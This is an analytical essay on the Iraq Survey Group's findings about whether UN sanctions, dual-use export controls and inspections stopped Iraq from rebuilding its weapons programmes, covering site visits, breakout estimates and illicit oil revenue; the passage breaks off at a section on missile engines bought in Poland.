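# The Iraq Survey Group's findings on whether sanctions and dual-use controls stopped Iraq from rebuilding its weapons programmes

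## The controls on Iraq and the group sent to check the result

The Iraq Survey Group (ISG) was the American, British and Australian team that searched Iraq for prohibited weapons, and for programmes to make them, after the invasion of March 2003. The United States had justified the war by citing Iraq's failure to comply with UN disarmament resolutions, and its forces expected to face chemical and possibly biological weapons. The ISG found no stockpile of chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, only a small number of chemical munitions made before 1990. It also found that Iraq had spent years buying goods abroad in breach of UN restrictions, and it concluded that Saddam Hussein, Iraq's president, intended to resume pursuing such weapons once the restrictions ended.

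The UN restricted Iraq's imports for more than twelve years before the war, and UN inspectors worked inside the country for over half of that time. The Iraq Survey Group's findings are the fullest evidence available on whether those controls kept Iraq from rebuilding its weapons programmes.

### What the Security Council banned

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990. Four days later the UN Security Council passed resolution 661, which cut off nearly all trade with Iraq apart from medicine and some food. The Council set up a committee of its members, known as the 661 Committee, to run the sanctions. An American-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait early in 1991, and in April the Council set the terms of a ceasefire.

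Those terms, set out in the UN Security Council's *Resolution 687 (1991)*, covered weapons as well as trade. Iraq had to accept the destruction or removal, under international supervision, of all its chemical and biological weapons, its stocks of agent, the related laboratories and factories, and its ballistic missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. It also had to give up nuclear weapons, any material usable in them and all related research, and promise never to acquire any of these things again. The ISG's use of "weapons of mass destruction" follows this list, so it includes the missiles. Other states had to continue refusing to supply Iraq with arms of any kind, including conventional ones.

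The Council also set conditions for lifting the ban on buying Iraqi goods, which in practice meant oil. The ban would lapse once the Council had approved a fund to compensate the victims of the invasion and agreed that Iraq had finished disarming. Iraq's main income therefore depended on a vote that the United States, as a permanent member, could veto. The Council set no such conditions for ending the ban on the weapons themselves, or for ending the long-term monitoring it ordered to back up that ban.

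### Goods with two uses

Dual-use goods were harder to control than weapons because the same equipment, materials or technology could have both civilian and weapons uses. A fermenter, for example, can grow vaccine or anthrax. Iraq's earlier weapons programmes had depended on dual-use goods from abroad. UNMOVIC's *Iraq's Procurement Activities*, a history by one of the two UN bodies that inspected Iraq, counts more than 200 foreign suppliers before 1990 and puts the imported share of the ingredients for chemical weapons agents at about 95 per cent. For biological weapons, Iraq had mostly taken equipment from its own civilian laboratories, which had bought it for legitimate purposes, so customs checks for suspicious buyers would not have stopped it.

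For the first six years, the rules gave exporting states much discretion. The Iraq Survey Group's *Suspected WMD-Related Dual-Use Goods and Procurement Transactions*, an annex to its main report, describes governments as having "a free hand" until 1996 in deciding what was suitable for Iraq. UNMOVIC's account of the same years is stricter and says the sanctions were supposed to stop every dual-use sale. Both accounts can be right, because dual-use goods formally needed the 661 Committee's approval, but exporters did not yet have to notify the inspectors of a sale, so each government in effect decided whether a given pump or chemical fell under the ban. Some dual-use items, including vaccines, went to Iraq lawfully.

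On 27 March 1996 the Council voted unanimously to tighten these controls, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Approves Export/Import Monitoring Mechanism* (1996). From then on, Iraq and the exporting state both had to give notice before any item on an agreed list was shipped. The notices went to a joint unit of the UN inspectors and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear programmes. States also had to report anything they learned about attempts to evade the controls.

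The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1051 (1996)* states that the notification system was meant to provide timely information and was not a licensing scheme. The 661 Committee still decided whether to permit exports, so a listed item needed both the committee's consent to be shipped to Iraq and a notice so that inspectors could look for it on arrival.

Trade soon grew. The Oil-for-Food programme, which began in late 1996, let Iraq sell oil and spend the proceeds on approved civilian goods, though Iraq also learned to draw illicit revenue from it. Getting contracts approved became slow. Any member of the Council could hold up a contract indefinitely, according to MEED's *UN simplifies Iraqi sanctions regime* (2002).

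In May 2002 the Council unanimously passed Resolution 1409 (United Nations, *Security Council Approves List of Revised Sanctions on Iraq*, 2002). The resolution reversed the earlier procedure by making approval the normal outcome for civilian goods, with the exceptions set out in a Goods Review List of some 300 pages. The list kept the dual-use items from the 1996 list and added others, such as advanced technology with uses in conventional arms. UN and IAEA experts checked each contract against it. If the contract included nothing on the list, UN officials approved the sale at once; otherwise, the 661 Committee decided. In an account of its own work (UN Security Council, 2003), the committee claimed that the change had eased humanitarian supply while strengthening control over dual-use goods. There was little time to test this claim, because the new procedure ran for less than ten months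 before the invasion. Nearly all the evidence on how well import control worked comes from the period under the older rules.

### Inspectors on the ground

Import controls could catch a fermenter at the border, but inspectors were needed to check how Iraq later used it. Inspectors also had to monitor equipment that Iraq already owned or could make itself, which import controls did not cover.

Resolution 687 created a special commission, UNSCOM, to deal with Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and missiles, and made the IAEA responsible for the nuclear programme. UNSCOM worked in Iraq from May 1991 to December 1998. Its tasks were to account for the old weapons and see that they were destroyed, and to monitor sites that might make them again. Inspection and import control supported each other in this monitoring. According to UNMOVIC, when goods they had been notified of arrived in Iraq,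 inspectors met them at the point of entry and followed them to warehouses and end users. They then compared the notices with the declarations that Iraq had to file twice a year.

Trade records could also reveal past weapons work. At one site inspectors found packaging from a foreign supplier of growth media, the nutrients laboratories use to grow bacteria. The supplier told them what kinds Iraq had bought and how much. Iraq had denied having an offensive biological weapons programme, but UNSCOM used those figures to press it on the subject, and in 1995 Iraq admitted to parts of the programme.

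UNSCOM (1996) called the new import rules the final building block of a "multi-layered control mechanism". The UN Security Council's record of the debate on resolution 1051 includes one delegate's prediction that Iraq "should no longer be able to produce weapons of mass destruction". But in its 1996 report, UNSCOM also said that it could not account for small but significant quantities of prohibited items and feared that Iraq might still be working on them.

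Iraq ended full cooperation with the inspectors in August 1998. In December UNSCOM and the IAEA pulled their inspectors out just before four days of American and British bombing, and Iraq did not let UNSCOM back. A year later the Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC, which Iraq also kept out. Saddam did not accept inspectors again until September 2002, when an American army was gathering around the country. The inspectors resumed work that November and left shortly before the invasion.

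For nearly four years, Iraq was under import control without inspection. Exporting states kept sending their notices, but Iraq stopped sending its own, and nobody could visit factories to see where the goods had gone. UNMOVIC concedes that the mechanism became less effective in those years. Intelligence agencies also lost the inspectors' data. American analysts had come to rely on it during the 1990s and had not developed their own sources to replace it, according to *Finding the Truth*, an article Charles Duelfer wrote for a CIA journal after leading the ISG's investigation.

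### The Iraq Survey Group

The ISG was the coalition's second attempt to search for weapons. During the invasion, a military unit called the 75th Expeditionary Task Force had moved between suspected sites as troops took the ground. Its purpose was to protect soldiers from weapons, and it found none. It did not gather evidence systematically, and the coalition lacked the troops to guard the sites afterwards, so looters emptied many of them. Former UNSCOM inspectors had advised the opposite. Duelfer writes that at a Pentagon conference in September 2002 they recommended an investigation that relied on help from Iraqis.

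In May 2003 the US defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, and the director of central intelligence, George Tenet, set up the ISG to carry out such an investigation. It also had secondary duties, including counterterrorism and the search for an American pilot shot down in 1991. Major General Keith Dayton of the US Army commanded it from a palace compound at Baghdad airport. About 1,600 people worked there, including support staff and contractors, but the group had only about 15 to 20 specialists on Iraqi weapons at any one time.

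Tenet chose the civilian advisers who directed the inquiry. The first, David Kay, had led nuclear inspections in Iraq for the IAEA in 1991. Kay followed leads to possible weapons from June to December 2003, concluded that there was no stockpile, and left. Duelfer took over in January 2004 and asked instead why Saddam's government had built weapons at some times and given them up at others, and what it had planned to do next.

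The ISG drew on four kinds of material:

- Sites. Before the war American agencies had listed more than 500 places with a possible link to weapons. ISG teams visited many of them, though at some the looters had left only a concrete slab.
- Documents. A centre in Qatar scanned about 36 million captured pages. By September 2004 linguists had examined and summarised roughly a third of them, and analysts asked for full translations of whatever looked useful. Some of the most exciting papers turned out to be forgeries.
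- People. The ISG interviewed hundreds of Iraqis, including senior officials in detention. After Saddam's capture in December 2003, a single FBI agent spent several hours a day with him for months.
- Money. Analysts obtained the oil ministry's complete records, on the reasoning that a government short of cash reveals its priorities in how it spends.

The Iraq Survey Group's analysts plotted Iraq's weapons decisions on a timeline alongside Security Council votes and changes in oil income.

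The Iraq Survey Group (2004) judged that in most respects it could gather less information than the UN inspectors before it. Insurgents made travel dangerous from late 2003, and four soldiers died protecting ISG missions. A typical analyst stayed only a couple of months, so new analysts kept asking detainees the same questions. Only the chaplain was there from the start until the report was drafted. The detainees had reason to slant their answers because they faced possible prosecution, and they could compare notes between interviews. Still, the ISG could question Saddam and his ministers after they had lost power, which no UN inspector had been able to do.

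The Iraq Survey Group (ISG) published its main findings on 30 September 2004 in what became known as the Duelfer report. It stopped visiting sites that November because of poor security, and the search was over by early 2005. A second printing, with several addenda, followed in March 2005 and is the better one to use because it corrects the first. Most of the changes are to the spelling of Arabic names, but one is serious. The first printing listed the Danish company Niro Atomizer under possible breaches of sanctions, and the ISG withdrew the passage because the equipment had reached Iraq before sanctions began.

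In the preface to the Iraq Survey Group's report, known as the Duelfer report, Duelfer writes that it "is not an Intelligence Community product" but his own independent judgement, reached by methods he chose. He adds that the three governments' intelligence services did not try to steer him. The October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq, by contrast, was a joint assessment by the American intelligence agencies.

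Duelfer had been deputy chairman of UNSCOM, and in the 1990s he was one of the intermediaries through whom senior Iraqis sent proposals to Washington. He knew many of the detainees personally, which made him and the other former inspectors on the team harder to fool. But his UNSCOM role also meant he was partly judging his own work when the report assessed what inspections had achieved. He responded to such doubts by insisting on publishing the evidence unclassified, so that others could interpret it differently.

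### Four separate questions

Duelfer thought that Iraq's weapons had caused too much trouble "to be reduced to simple binary discussions" of whether they existed at a given moment. He had a point, but public argument after the war also tended to confuse several questions that have different answers.

1. Did Iraq hold prohibited weapons in 2003? It had no chemical, biological or nuclear weapons beyond a few old chemical munitions, but it did have missiles that UNMOVIC had ruled illegal that February.
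2. Was it running programmes to make them? For missiles, yes; the ISG found no active programme for the other three kinds.
3. Could it have restarted the programmes that had ended? In part: people and dual-use plant remained that could have produced simple chemical or biological agents far sooner than a nuclear weapon.
4. Did it intend to? Duelfer judged that Saddam did, once sanctions were gone, although there was no written plan.

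Supporters of the war could accurately quote the Duelfer report's last answer, and opponents could quote its first. Inspectors can find a weapon or a working production line, while import rules mostly limit what a country could build later. Neither can establish what a ruler wants, so for Saddam's intentions the ISG had to rely on what he and the men around him chose to tell it.

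## What site visits showed about weapons and production capability

Physical evidence bears on the first three of these questions. ISG teams searched for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and the production lines for them, and inspected civilian factories to judge how long the staff would need to switch them to making weapons. The results were rather different for each type of weapon. Twelve years earlier, Iraq had got rid of most of what the teams were looking for, in a way that nobody could properly check.

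### The unrecorded destruction of 1991

The first UN inspections, in June and July 1991, were more intrusive than Iraq had expected. Iraq began by hiding weapons from the inspectors. Duelfer writes in his covering message to the Iraq Survey Group report that Saddam decided over that summer to eliminate his existing stocks, despite the reluctance of Husayn Kamil, the son-in-law who ran his military industries. Duelfer calls this "a tactical retreat", in which Iraq would do enough to claim that it had complied, so that sanctions would end. Iraq kept some production plant that it thought it could pass off as civilian, and it admitted nothing about biological weapons.

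Iraq destroyed its undeclared weapons in secret, without the international supervision that the ceasefire terms required. Its crews blew up missiles and warheads and buried them in the desert, and melted down other items, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, an American research institute. Iraq kept at least three banned missiles that summer and hid tooling for making more, which it says it later destroyed.

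Iraq told UNSCOM about the destruction in March 1992. In a November 1997 letter to the Security Council, it said that nobody had kept written or visual records, because "it was not foreseen that Iraq needed to prove the destruction to anybody".

UNSCOM needed such records because it worked by material balance. It started with what Iraq had made or bought, subtracted what Iraq had used, lost or destroyed, and tried to explain the remainder. The Iraq Inquiry, the official British inquiry into the war, lists UNSCOM's remainders for chemical weapons as some 16,000 empty munitions, 550 munitions filled with mustard gas, and around 4,000 tons of key precursors, the chemicals from which agents are made. It attributes the munitions gap mainly to the unilateral destruction. The starting figures were also uncertain, since nobody could verify how many munitions Iraq had acquired and fired before 1988.

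A remainder of this kind includes the errors in every figure used to calculate it, and is easily misread as a count of hidden weapons. By Duelfer's count, Iraq used 101,000 chemical munitions in its war with Iran. An error of half a per cent in that figure alone would be about 500 munitions.

### Chemical weapons

In *Regime Strategic Intent*, its summary of key findings, the ISG judges that Iraq destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons stockpile in 1991. It reports no credible sign that Iraq made chemical munitions after that, though its teams found a small number of old, abandoned ones.

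Iraq had too much conventional ammunition for the Iraq Survey Group's teams to examine all of it, and a shell full of mustard gas can look much like one full of explosive. The teams therefore went to the places where storage or deployment of chemical weapons seemed most likely, including 11 big depots with suspected links to such weapons. They found plausible innocent explanations for what had looked suspicious before the war.

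Saddam's son Uday, who led a militia called the Fedayeen Saddam, reportedly tried to get chemical weapons to use against the invasion. The ISG found no evidence that Iraqis ever received any, and no credible evidence that units in the field knew of a plan to use them. This isn't conclusive, because Saddam shared such matters with very few people and might have kept them from his son. But if Iraq had a usable stockpile, it would have been odd for neither the troops nor Saddam's family to be able to reach it in the last weeks of the regime.

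The factories matter more for whether Iraq could have restarted production. War damage and sanctions had crippled its civilian chemical industry, which began to recover only in the mid-1990s, with new plants and, later, money diverted from Oil-for-Food. By 2003 the industry had not regained its 1990 output or technical level. The ISG found no production units set up to make agents or their key precursors, but it found that the industry employed researchers, production managers and weapons specialists from the old programme, and that its engineers had become good at adapting old equipment to replace what they could not import.

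The ISG estimated Iraq's breakout capability, meaning its ability to produce a weapon within a stated time of deciding to. Based on the chemicals in the country, the state of the plants and interviews with scientists, it judged that Iraq could probably have made large quantities of mustard gas within three to six months. The estimate for nerve agents has less support because it came from one former nerve-agent expert, who thought Iraq could make significant quantities within two years if it could import the phosphorus precursors.

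Mustard gas is a fairly simple compound of carbon, hydrogen, chlorine and sulphur, all of which a country with an oil industry and its own sulphur can find at home. Nerve agents such as sarin require phosphorus in the form of reactive intermediate chemicals, which relatively few plants make and which exporting countries watch. Skill at improvising with old vessels and pipes is little help without these chemicals. Smuggling a few bottles would not have been enough either, because the precursor needed is roughly proportional to the agent produced, and a military stockpile of many tons would have required shipments on the same scale.

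Iraq had imported nearly all of its chemical weapons ingredients before 1990, so a bulk order for precursors was the step outsiders were most likely to notice. The ISG found that Iraq's illicit buying network had brought in dual-use laboratory equipment and chemicals, but found no sign that the network had bought precursors in bulk or that Iraq had used it to try to obtain large quantities of the phosphorus compounds. The Arms Control Association, an American organisation that follows arms treaties, also highlighted the lack of bulk purchases in its account of the report.

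Iraq would have had less trouble with the shells and bombs themselves, because it made its own conventional munitions throughout the 1990s and had previously adapted many of the same types for chemical agents. The ISG found hardware at a few military depots that may have been experimental chemical rounds, but it could not establish what the hardware was for or when it was made.

All these times assume that the government had decided to go ahead and that nobody interfered. While inspectors were in the country, a chemical plant that spent three to six months converting to mustard gas production would have run a serious risk of a visit. There was no such risk between December 1998 and November 2002, but even so the ISG found no sign that Iraq had tried this.

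Expertise from the old chemical weapons programme remained in Iraq after the invasion. Insurgents sought out former chemical weapons experts and tried to fill munitions with chemical agent. Duelfer testified that a series of raids had probably contained the problem before it became a major threat.

### Biological weapons

Iraq hid its biological programme more thoroughly than its other weapons programmes. According to *Biological Warfare*, the ISG's chapter on the subject, by January 1991 Iraq had more than 100 bombs and at least 25 missile warheads filled with anthrax spores, botulinum toxin or aflatoxin (a poison made by mould), and thousands of litres more of these agents in storage. After the ceasefire, Iraq's leaders decided not to declare the programme and ordered their staff to erase the evidence.

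The main factory, Al Hakam, carried on under a civilian cover while Iraq was under sanctions and UN inspectors were in the country. It made a biopesticide from a bacterium related to anthrax and worked on single-cell protein, a food grown from microbes. Both used the equipment that had produced weapons agents. Between 1992 and 1994 Iraq greatly expanded the site. It installed five-cubic-metre fermenters, which import controls could not stop because they were built in Iraq. It also extended the power and water supply and put up buildings for fermenters ten times as large.

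The Iraq Inquiry recounts that UNSCOM reviewed Iraq's whole biological programme in autumn 1994 and tried to draw up a material balance of equipment and growth media. The review strengthened UNSCOM's suspicion that the Al Hakam plant was a weapons factory. Iraq admitted to an offensive programme in 1995, and in 1996 its workers demolished Al Hakam under UNSCOM's supervision. UNSCOM also disabled a foot-and-mouth vaccine plant at Al Dawrah, where Iraq had made botulinum toxin, by pouring concrete and foam into the ducts of its containment system. When the ISG visited, the Al Dawrah plant was a veterinary storage depot with freezers full of dead virus samples.

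The ISG judged that Iraq had given up its biological weapons programme by late 1995. Iraq's economy was then at its lowest point, and discovery of the programme would have ruined its case for ending sanctions. For the years after 1996, the ISG found no direct evidence of plans for a new programme or of biological work for military purposes. It found no sign of interest in biological weapons at Saddam's level, although interest in chemical and nuclear weapons continued.

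*Bulk BW Agents*, the Iraq Survey Group (ISG) annex on biological warfare (BW), describes the sites that ISG teams visited. At an agricultural research centre inside the Tuwaitha nuclear complex, teams spent several days listing fermenters and similar equipment. Many pieces carried UNSCOM's tags, including a 750-litre steel fermenter that Iraq had declared. Iraq had never declared others, such as a 5-litre fermenter. Staff had put some laboratory equipment underground, probably to protect it from bombing. The ISG once thought that researchers there were trying to make a bacterium used as a biopesticide harmful to humans, but later found no evidence for this. It also found no sign that anyone had used the equipment for weapons or intended to.

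At other sites, the findings depended heavily on what others had removed or destroyed before the visit. The Al Kindi veterinary vaccine company was still operating, and every known tagged item was in its place. At the Al Razi centre, which worked on diagnostic kits, looters had left vials of cholera and typhoid bacteria scattered about, and four tagged items were missing. Someone had also burned documents and equipment there, apparently in an organised way. At Al Hamath, a pilot plant, a local man claimed that the military had removed all the equipment before UNMOVIC came. Looters had then stripped the building. Samples from the empty plant tested negative, but this is weak evidence about what it had once contained.

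A castor oil factory near Fallujah produced leftover bean mash containing ricin, a poison, and UNSCOM required the company to burn it. The company complied while inspectors remained in Iraq. Nobody saw it burn the mash after it rebuilt the plant following the bombing of December 1998. The company may have stopped, or there may just have been no inspectors there to see it.

The ISG judged that Iraq would have had "great difficulty" re-establishing an effective biological production capability, but could have had an elementary programme running within a few weeks to a few months of a decision to start one. Replacing Al Hakam would have required foreign equipment, spare parts, reliable utilities and trained staff, all of which had become scarce, and a project that large would have attracted attention abroad. An elementary programme needed only a few experienced scientists, some technicians and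 fermenters of the kind that civilian institutes already had. *Biological Warfare* ranks expertise well above plant, which is why demolishing a factory sets back a biological programme less than a chemical or nuclear one.

The scientists would also have needed seed stocks, the living cultures from which they grow an agent. Rihab Taha, who had run the bacterial programme, claimed she destroyed hers in early 1992, but the ISG could not verify this. Another official kept some cultures until 2003, when the ISG recovered them. Inspectors had missed these for years and probably could not have found them, since cultures take up so little room.

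The account of Iraq's old biological weapons remains incomplete. Iraq declared 25 warheads and 157 bombs filled with biological agent, though the number of bombs is uncertain. The ISG judged that Iraq had secretly destroyed all the warheads and at least 132 of the bombs, which leaves up to 25 bombs whose fragments nobody has found. Any that survived would probably contain only degraded agent by now.

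There is no clear account of the agent stored in bulk. Iraq had probably produced thousands of litres of anthrax that it never declared. One man who had worked in the programme told the Iraq Survey Group that about 550 kilograms of growth medium, which Iraq had reported as lost, had gone into this undeclared production. Repeated interviews with people who should have known did not confirm this. Another scientist described the destruction of three tons of anthrax at Al 'Aziziyah.

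In 1991 Taha's team dumped deactivated anthrax, and probably at least one other agent, at Ar Radwaniyah, a site surrounded by Special Republican Guard barracks and within sight of a presidential palace. The staff concealed both the dumping places and the amounts. The main reason they gave was fear that the regime would find out about the dumping, which has little to do with saving weapons for later. They kept up the false account when Iraq admitted the programme in 1995, through the return of inspectors in 2002, and for several months after the regime fell.

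The inspectors were right to believe that Iraq was lying about its anthrax, but the ISG judged it very unlikely that Iraq had kept any of the undeclared agent until 2003. The ISG could not prove either that some had survived or that all had been destroyed. The lie had made it impossible for the UN to accept Iraq's account. Quite junior people may have been responsible for it, and the ISG also never established how far up the chain of command anyone knew.

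The ISG also examined two trailers that coalition forces had captured in 2003 and suspected of being mobile biological factories. It concluded that their makers had almost certainly built them to generate hydrogen.

### Nuclear weapons

The nuclear findings are the least ambiguous. Saddam ended the programme in 1991, after the Gulf War, and the ISG found no evidence of concerted efforts to restart it. According to *Regime Strategic Intent*, Iraq's ability to rebuild it "progressively decayed" after that. As with biological weapons, Saddam had first tried to conceal the whole programme, but inspections forced him to admit that it existed and to destroy or surrender parts of it.

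Civilian industry can contribute much less to nuclear weapons than to the others. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and making either takes a large specialised plant and years of work. No civilian plant could do this within weeks, the way a vaccine factory could produce a crude biological agent. Iraq was left with only its scientists and documents, and it tried to keep both. Saddam gave specific instructions to hide documents. From about 1992 the government moved many nuclear scientists into related jobs at the Military Industrialization Commission (MIC), the state body that ran arms production. It barred them from leaving their jobs or the country, and in the late 1990s it gave large pay rises to staff at the MIC and the atomic energy commission.

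The ISG found two scientists who had kept documents and technology for enriching uranium, apparently on their own initiative and expecting the work to resume one day. It also examined projects that might have helped a future nuclear programme, such as a copper vapour laser and a rail gun (a device that fires projectiles by electromagnetic force), but found no indication that they were meant for this. These projects probably slowed the loss of skills but did not stop it. The ISG's key findings estimate how long Iraq would have needed to restart mustard gas production, but give no such estimate for a nuclear programme.

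### A register with two uses

To file the declarations that UN inspectors demanded, Iraq had to keep track of its dual-use equipment. The ISG found that this led to a national system of control over the most important plants. By 2003 the government could follow the location and use of all its existing dual-use process equipment. If Saddam had ordered a return to chemical weapons, officials could have quickly found and moved the vessels and pumps they needed.

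Such a register could be very useful to a country that struggled to import new equipment. The inspectors had built it to detect the movement of equipment. While they were in Iraq, it supported compliance and was more useful to them than to Saddam, because they would notice a missing vessel at their next visit. After they left in 1998, they could no longer check the register, but Iraq still had it, which would have made restarting a weapons programme easier.

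The ISG found no evidence that Iraq had used the register for weapons. Its own teams used the tags to establish that no known items were missing from Al Kindi and that four were missing from Al Razi. But a tag system covers only what the owner has declared or an inspector has found, as the undeclared fermenters at Tuwaitha show.

### What the search could have missed

The weight of a negative finding depends on its detection probability, the chance that the search would have found a violation if there had been one. This was high for a large factory making nerve agent but could be close to zero for a laboratory.

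The worst gap concerned the Iraqi Intelligence Service, which ran secret laboratories from 1991 to 2003. Iraq never declared them, and neither UNSCOM nor UNMOVIC knew they existed. Their staff developed poisons, mainly for intelligence operations such as assassinations, and tested some on human beings, who died. Sources told the ISG that one section planned to make mustard gas and sarin, but the ISG had no evidence that it ever did. Searches of laboratories, safe houses and disposal sites found no chemical weapons research. However, many of these places had been cleaned out by the regime before the war or emptied by looters, and the officials in charge said very little. The lack of finds is therefore weak evidence about what went on there, though it is rather stronger evidence against a stockpile for an army, which would have needed far larger premises.

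Duelfer wrote that where the ISG had found no evidence of something, it might be more accurate to say that "we recognized no evidence". Iraqi officials had spent years learning what inspectors and intelligence analysts looked for. In 1994 an Iraqi minister asked him, "Why do you Americans always attack buildings?" American analysts identified a building from the air, decided what it was used for, and assumed that bombing it would end that activity. The Iraqis responded by moving the important equipment out and dispersing it where analysts could not make sense of it from satellite images.

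This warning is fair, but it applies most to decisions that Saddam never wrote down and to small biological work. It applies much less to bulk precursors or a uranium enrichment plant, which specialists know how to recognise. Taken too far, it would also make the conclusions impossible to refute, since one can always suppose that the searchers saw the evidence but didn't recognise it.

In a note to the March 2005 printing of the Iraq Survey Group (ISG) report, Duelfer expressed confidence in the overall picture. He expected any surprise to involve biological weapons, because their facilities are small. But he thought that if anything had survived, one of the many participants available for questioning would probably have given a concrete hint of it. He left open whether weapons or materials had left Iraq before the war, as some reports claimed. Poor security had forced the ISG to suspend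 its plans to investigate those reports.

The same note describes continuing reports of weapons inside Iraq. Most were scams or mistakes, and a "very limited number" led to old chemical munitions made before 1990. But The New York Times reported in October 2014 that American troops had found roughly 5,000 chemical warheads, shells and bombs in Iraq between 2004 and 2011, all made before 1991, and that some had injured the soldiers who handled them.

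These discoveries show that Iraq had more than "a few old munitions", though 5,000 is only about a twentieth of the number it had used against Iran. They do not show that Iraq produced chemical weapons after 1991 or that Saddam's government had a usable stockpile. But they suggest that the ISG had little chance of finding any particular shell in a country full of ammunition. The case that Iraq had stopped making chemical weapons therefore rests much less on the depots than on the factories, where the ISG found no production lines, and on the absence of precursor purchases.

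## What contracts and payment records showed about illicit procurement

Iraq could do little with its remaining scientists and factories without equipment and materials from abroad, and buying these left a paper trail. A single order produces offers, a contract, shipping and customs papers and several bank transfers, and leaves copies with suppliers, banks and officials in more than one country. UNMOVIC found that inspectors could find parts of this trail despite Iraq's efforts to conceal it. The ISG also had captured records from the oil ministry, the central bank and the MIC.

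The contracts and payment records contain the strongest evidence that the controls failed. Iraq earned billions of dollars outside UN control and spent some of it on arms and missile parts that the embargo barred all states from selling it. The evidence on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons is much weaker, because most of the suspicious entries concern goods that a company offered to Iraq and that may never have arrived.

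### Where the money came from

*Regime Strategic Intent* estimates that Iraq earned more than $11 billion outside UN control between the early 1990s and the invasion. The Protocols, Iraq's trade agreements with neighbouring governments, brought in over $7.5 billion of this. Kickbacks and surcharges on Oil-for-Food trade added about $2 billion, and private oil sales, which Iraqis also called border trade or smuggling, added another $990 million.

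Under the Protocols, Iraq sold oil to Jordan, Syria, Turkey and Egypt outside the Oil-for-Food programme. It had to offer a discount, and Syria and Turkey paid about $6 less than the UN's authorised price for crude. Syria could then use the cheap Iraqi oil at home and export its own at the market price.

Iraq collected surcharges on lawful oil sales. Oil-for-Food buyers paid into an account that the UN supervised, so Iraq could not take the proceeds directly. Its state oil marketing organisation therefore kept the official price as low as it could, which left buyers a profit they could share with Iraq. In September 2000 it began asking them for a surcharge of 10 cents a barrel, and in January 2001 it raised this to between 25 and 35 cents. Some companies refused to pay. Others paid into accounts in Jordan and Lebanon or delivered cash to Iraqi embassies, most often the one in Moscow. From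 October 2001 Britain and the United States acted to remove the excess profit, and the last surcharge invoice dates from September 2002.

Kickbacks worked the same way on imports. A supplier who had bid $1 million for spare parts would write the contract for $1.1 million. The UN paid the full amount from its account, and the extra $100,000 went to an Iraqi account, often disguised as a fee for after-sales service.

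The Iraq Survey Group's detailed chapter on revenue has a slightly lower total than the key findings, $10.9 billion. Its estimates differ a good deal in quality:

| Source of income | ISG estimate | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan Protocol | $4.4 billion | Debt figures, press reports and adjusted invoices up to 2001, then recorded payments |
| Syria Protocol | $2.8 billion | Recorded payments |
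| Turkey Protocol | $710 million | Recorded payments |
| Egypt Protocol | $33 million | Recorded payments |
| Kickbacks on imports | $1.5 billion | Calculation that assumes a kickback of 10 per cent |
| Surcharges on oil | $229 million | Recorded payments |
| Private oil sales | $1.2 billion | Estimate of $30 million a year up to 1997, then recorded payments and barter invoices |

Leaving Jordan aside, payments in the oil marketing organisation's books account for about $4.3 billion of the total. The notes on method that follow the ISG's annex *Iraq Economic Data (1989-2003)* explain how analysts arrived at the rest. Iraqi sources gave little information on kickbacks, for example, so the analysts started with the $31 billion of goods that the UN delivered under Oil-for-Food and subtracted the share it had bought for the Kurdish north. They spread the remaining $29 billion over the programme's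 six-month phases in proportion to oil earnings, then took 10 per cent of the amounts for the phases in which Iraq ran the kickback scheme.

The ISG's figures for kickbacks and surcharges add up to $1.74 billion. The independent inquiry into Oil-for-Food that UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan set up in 2004 reached a similar total of $1.8 billion (Democracy Now!, 2005), which supports the ISG's calculation.

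Sources agree less on the total. The press report *Panel Pegs Illicit Iraq Earnings at $21.3 Billion* gives an estimate for 1991 to 2003 by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, which is nearly twice the ISG's figure. The subcommittee drew on earlier studies, including the ISG's, so its estimate is not an independent check. The Jordanian trade shows how much such totals depend on what is counted.

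Jordan relied on Iraqi oil, and in May 1991 the 661 Committee "took note" of its imports without approving or condemning them. The ISG acknowledges in its notes on method that the trade was not illicit, because the UN knew about it, but still counts its $4.4 billion in the total. Without Jordan, the total falls to about $6.5 billion.

Much of the other trade was hardly secret either. MEED's *Financing a weapons programme* describes a pre-war report in which the Coalition for International Justice, an American non-profit group, wrote that anyone watching the Gulf ports, or Iraq's land crossings into Turkey and Jordan, could see how large the trade was. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iraq* (2007), a briefing for members of the US Congress, investigators in several inquiries questioned why the members of the 661 Committee, including the United States, had not acted to stop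 these oil sales over ten years. A good part of Iraq's income therefore came from trade that governments knew about and tolerated.

Iraq's illicit income grew quickly in the last years before the invasion. The ISG's figures average roughly $270 million a year for 1996 and 1997, nearly all of it from Jordan. From 2000 until the invasion they average more than $2 billion a year, because the Syrian and Turkish Protocols, the surcharges and the kickback scheme all began in 2000. The growth looks smaller when measured from the early 1990s, since the estimates for 1991 to 1995 are higher than those for 1996 and 1997, at about $430 million a year. They are higher because the analysts also counted $1 billion of debt that Iraq ran up with Jordan in that period. For 1996 to 1998 they used only the trade figures in press and other reports, so some of the apparent fall in the middle of the decade may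 come from the change of method.

Much of this income never became cash that Saddam could spend as he liked. Jordan paid almost entirely in credit for goods bought in or through Jordan, and about $444 million of that credit remained in March 2003. Syria kept 60 per cent of Iraq's earnings in an account for Syrian goods or foreign goods bought through Syria, and Turkey kept 70 per cent on similar terms. Nearly half of the private oil sales after 1997 were barter. Iraq also spent heavily on palaces and mosques, and the head of the MIC recalled that a wave of this building in the late 1990s employed 7,000 workers. Still, the MIC's budget rose from $7.8 million in 1996 to $500 million in 2003. The Syrian credit was especially useful to the MIC because Syria was more willing than Iraq's other neighbours to let military goods through.

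Iraq also used its lawful oil sales to gain support abroad by handing out vouchers for the right to buy oil. Recipients outside the oil business could resell the vouchers for a profit of 10 to 35 cents a barrel. Recipients in Russia, France and China, three of the five permanent members of the Security Council, together received 55 per cent of the oil. The ISG published the lists of names, and Iraqi officials confirmed that those named had received allocations, but the ISG had no direct evidence that the individuals and political organisations listed ever received the proceeds.

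### Buying missile engines in Poland

Iraq's best-documented purchase for a prohibited weapon was of rocket engines for the Al Samud II, a liquid-fuelled missile that turned out to exceed the 150-kilometre limit. The engine came from the SA-2, or Volga, a Soviet-designed anti-aircraft missile. Many countries had old SA-2s to dispose of.

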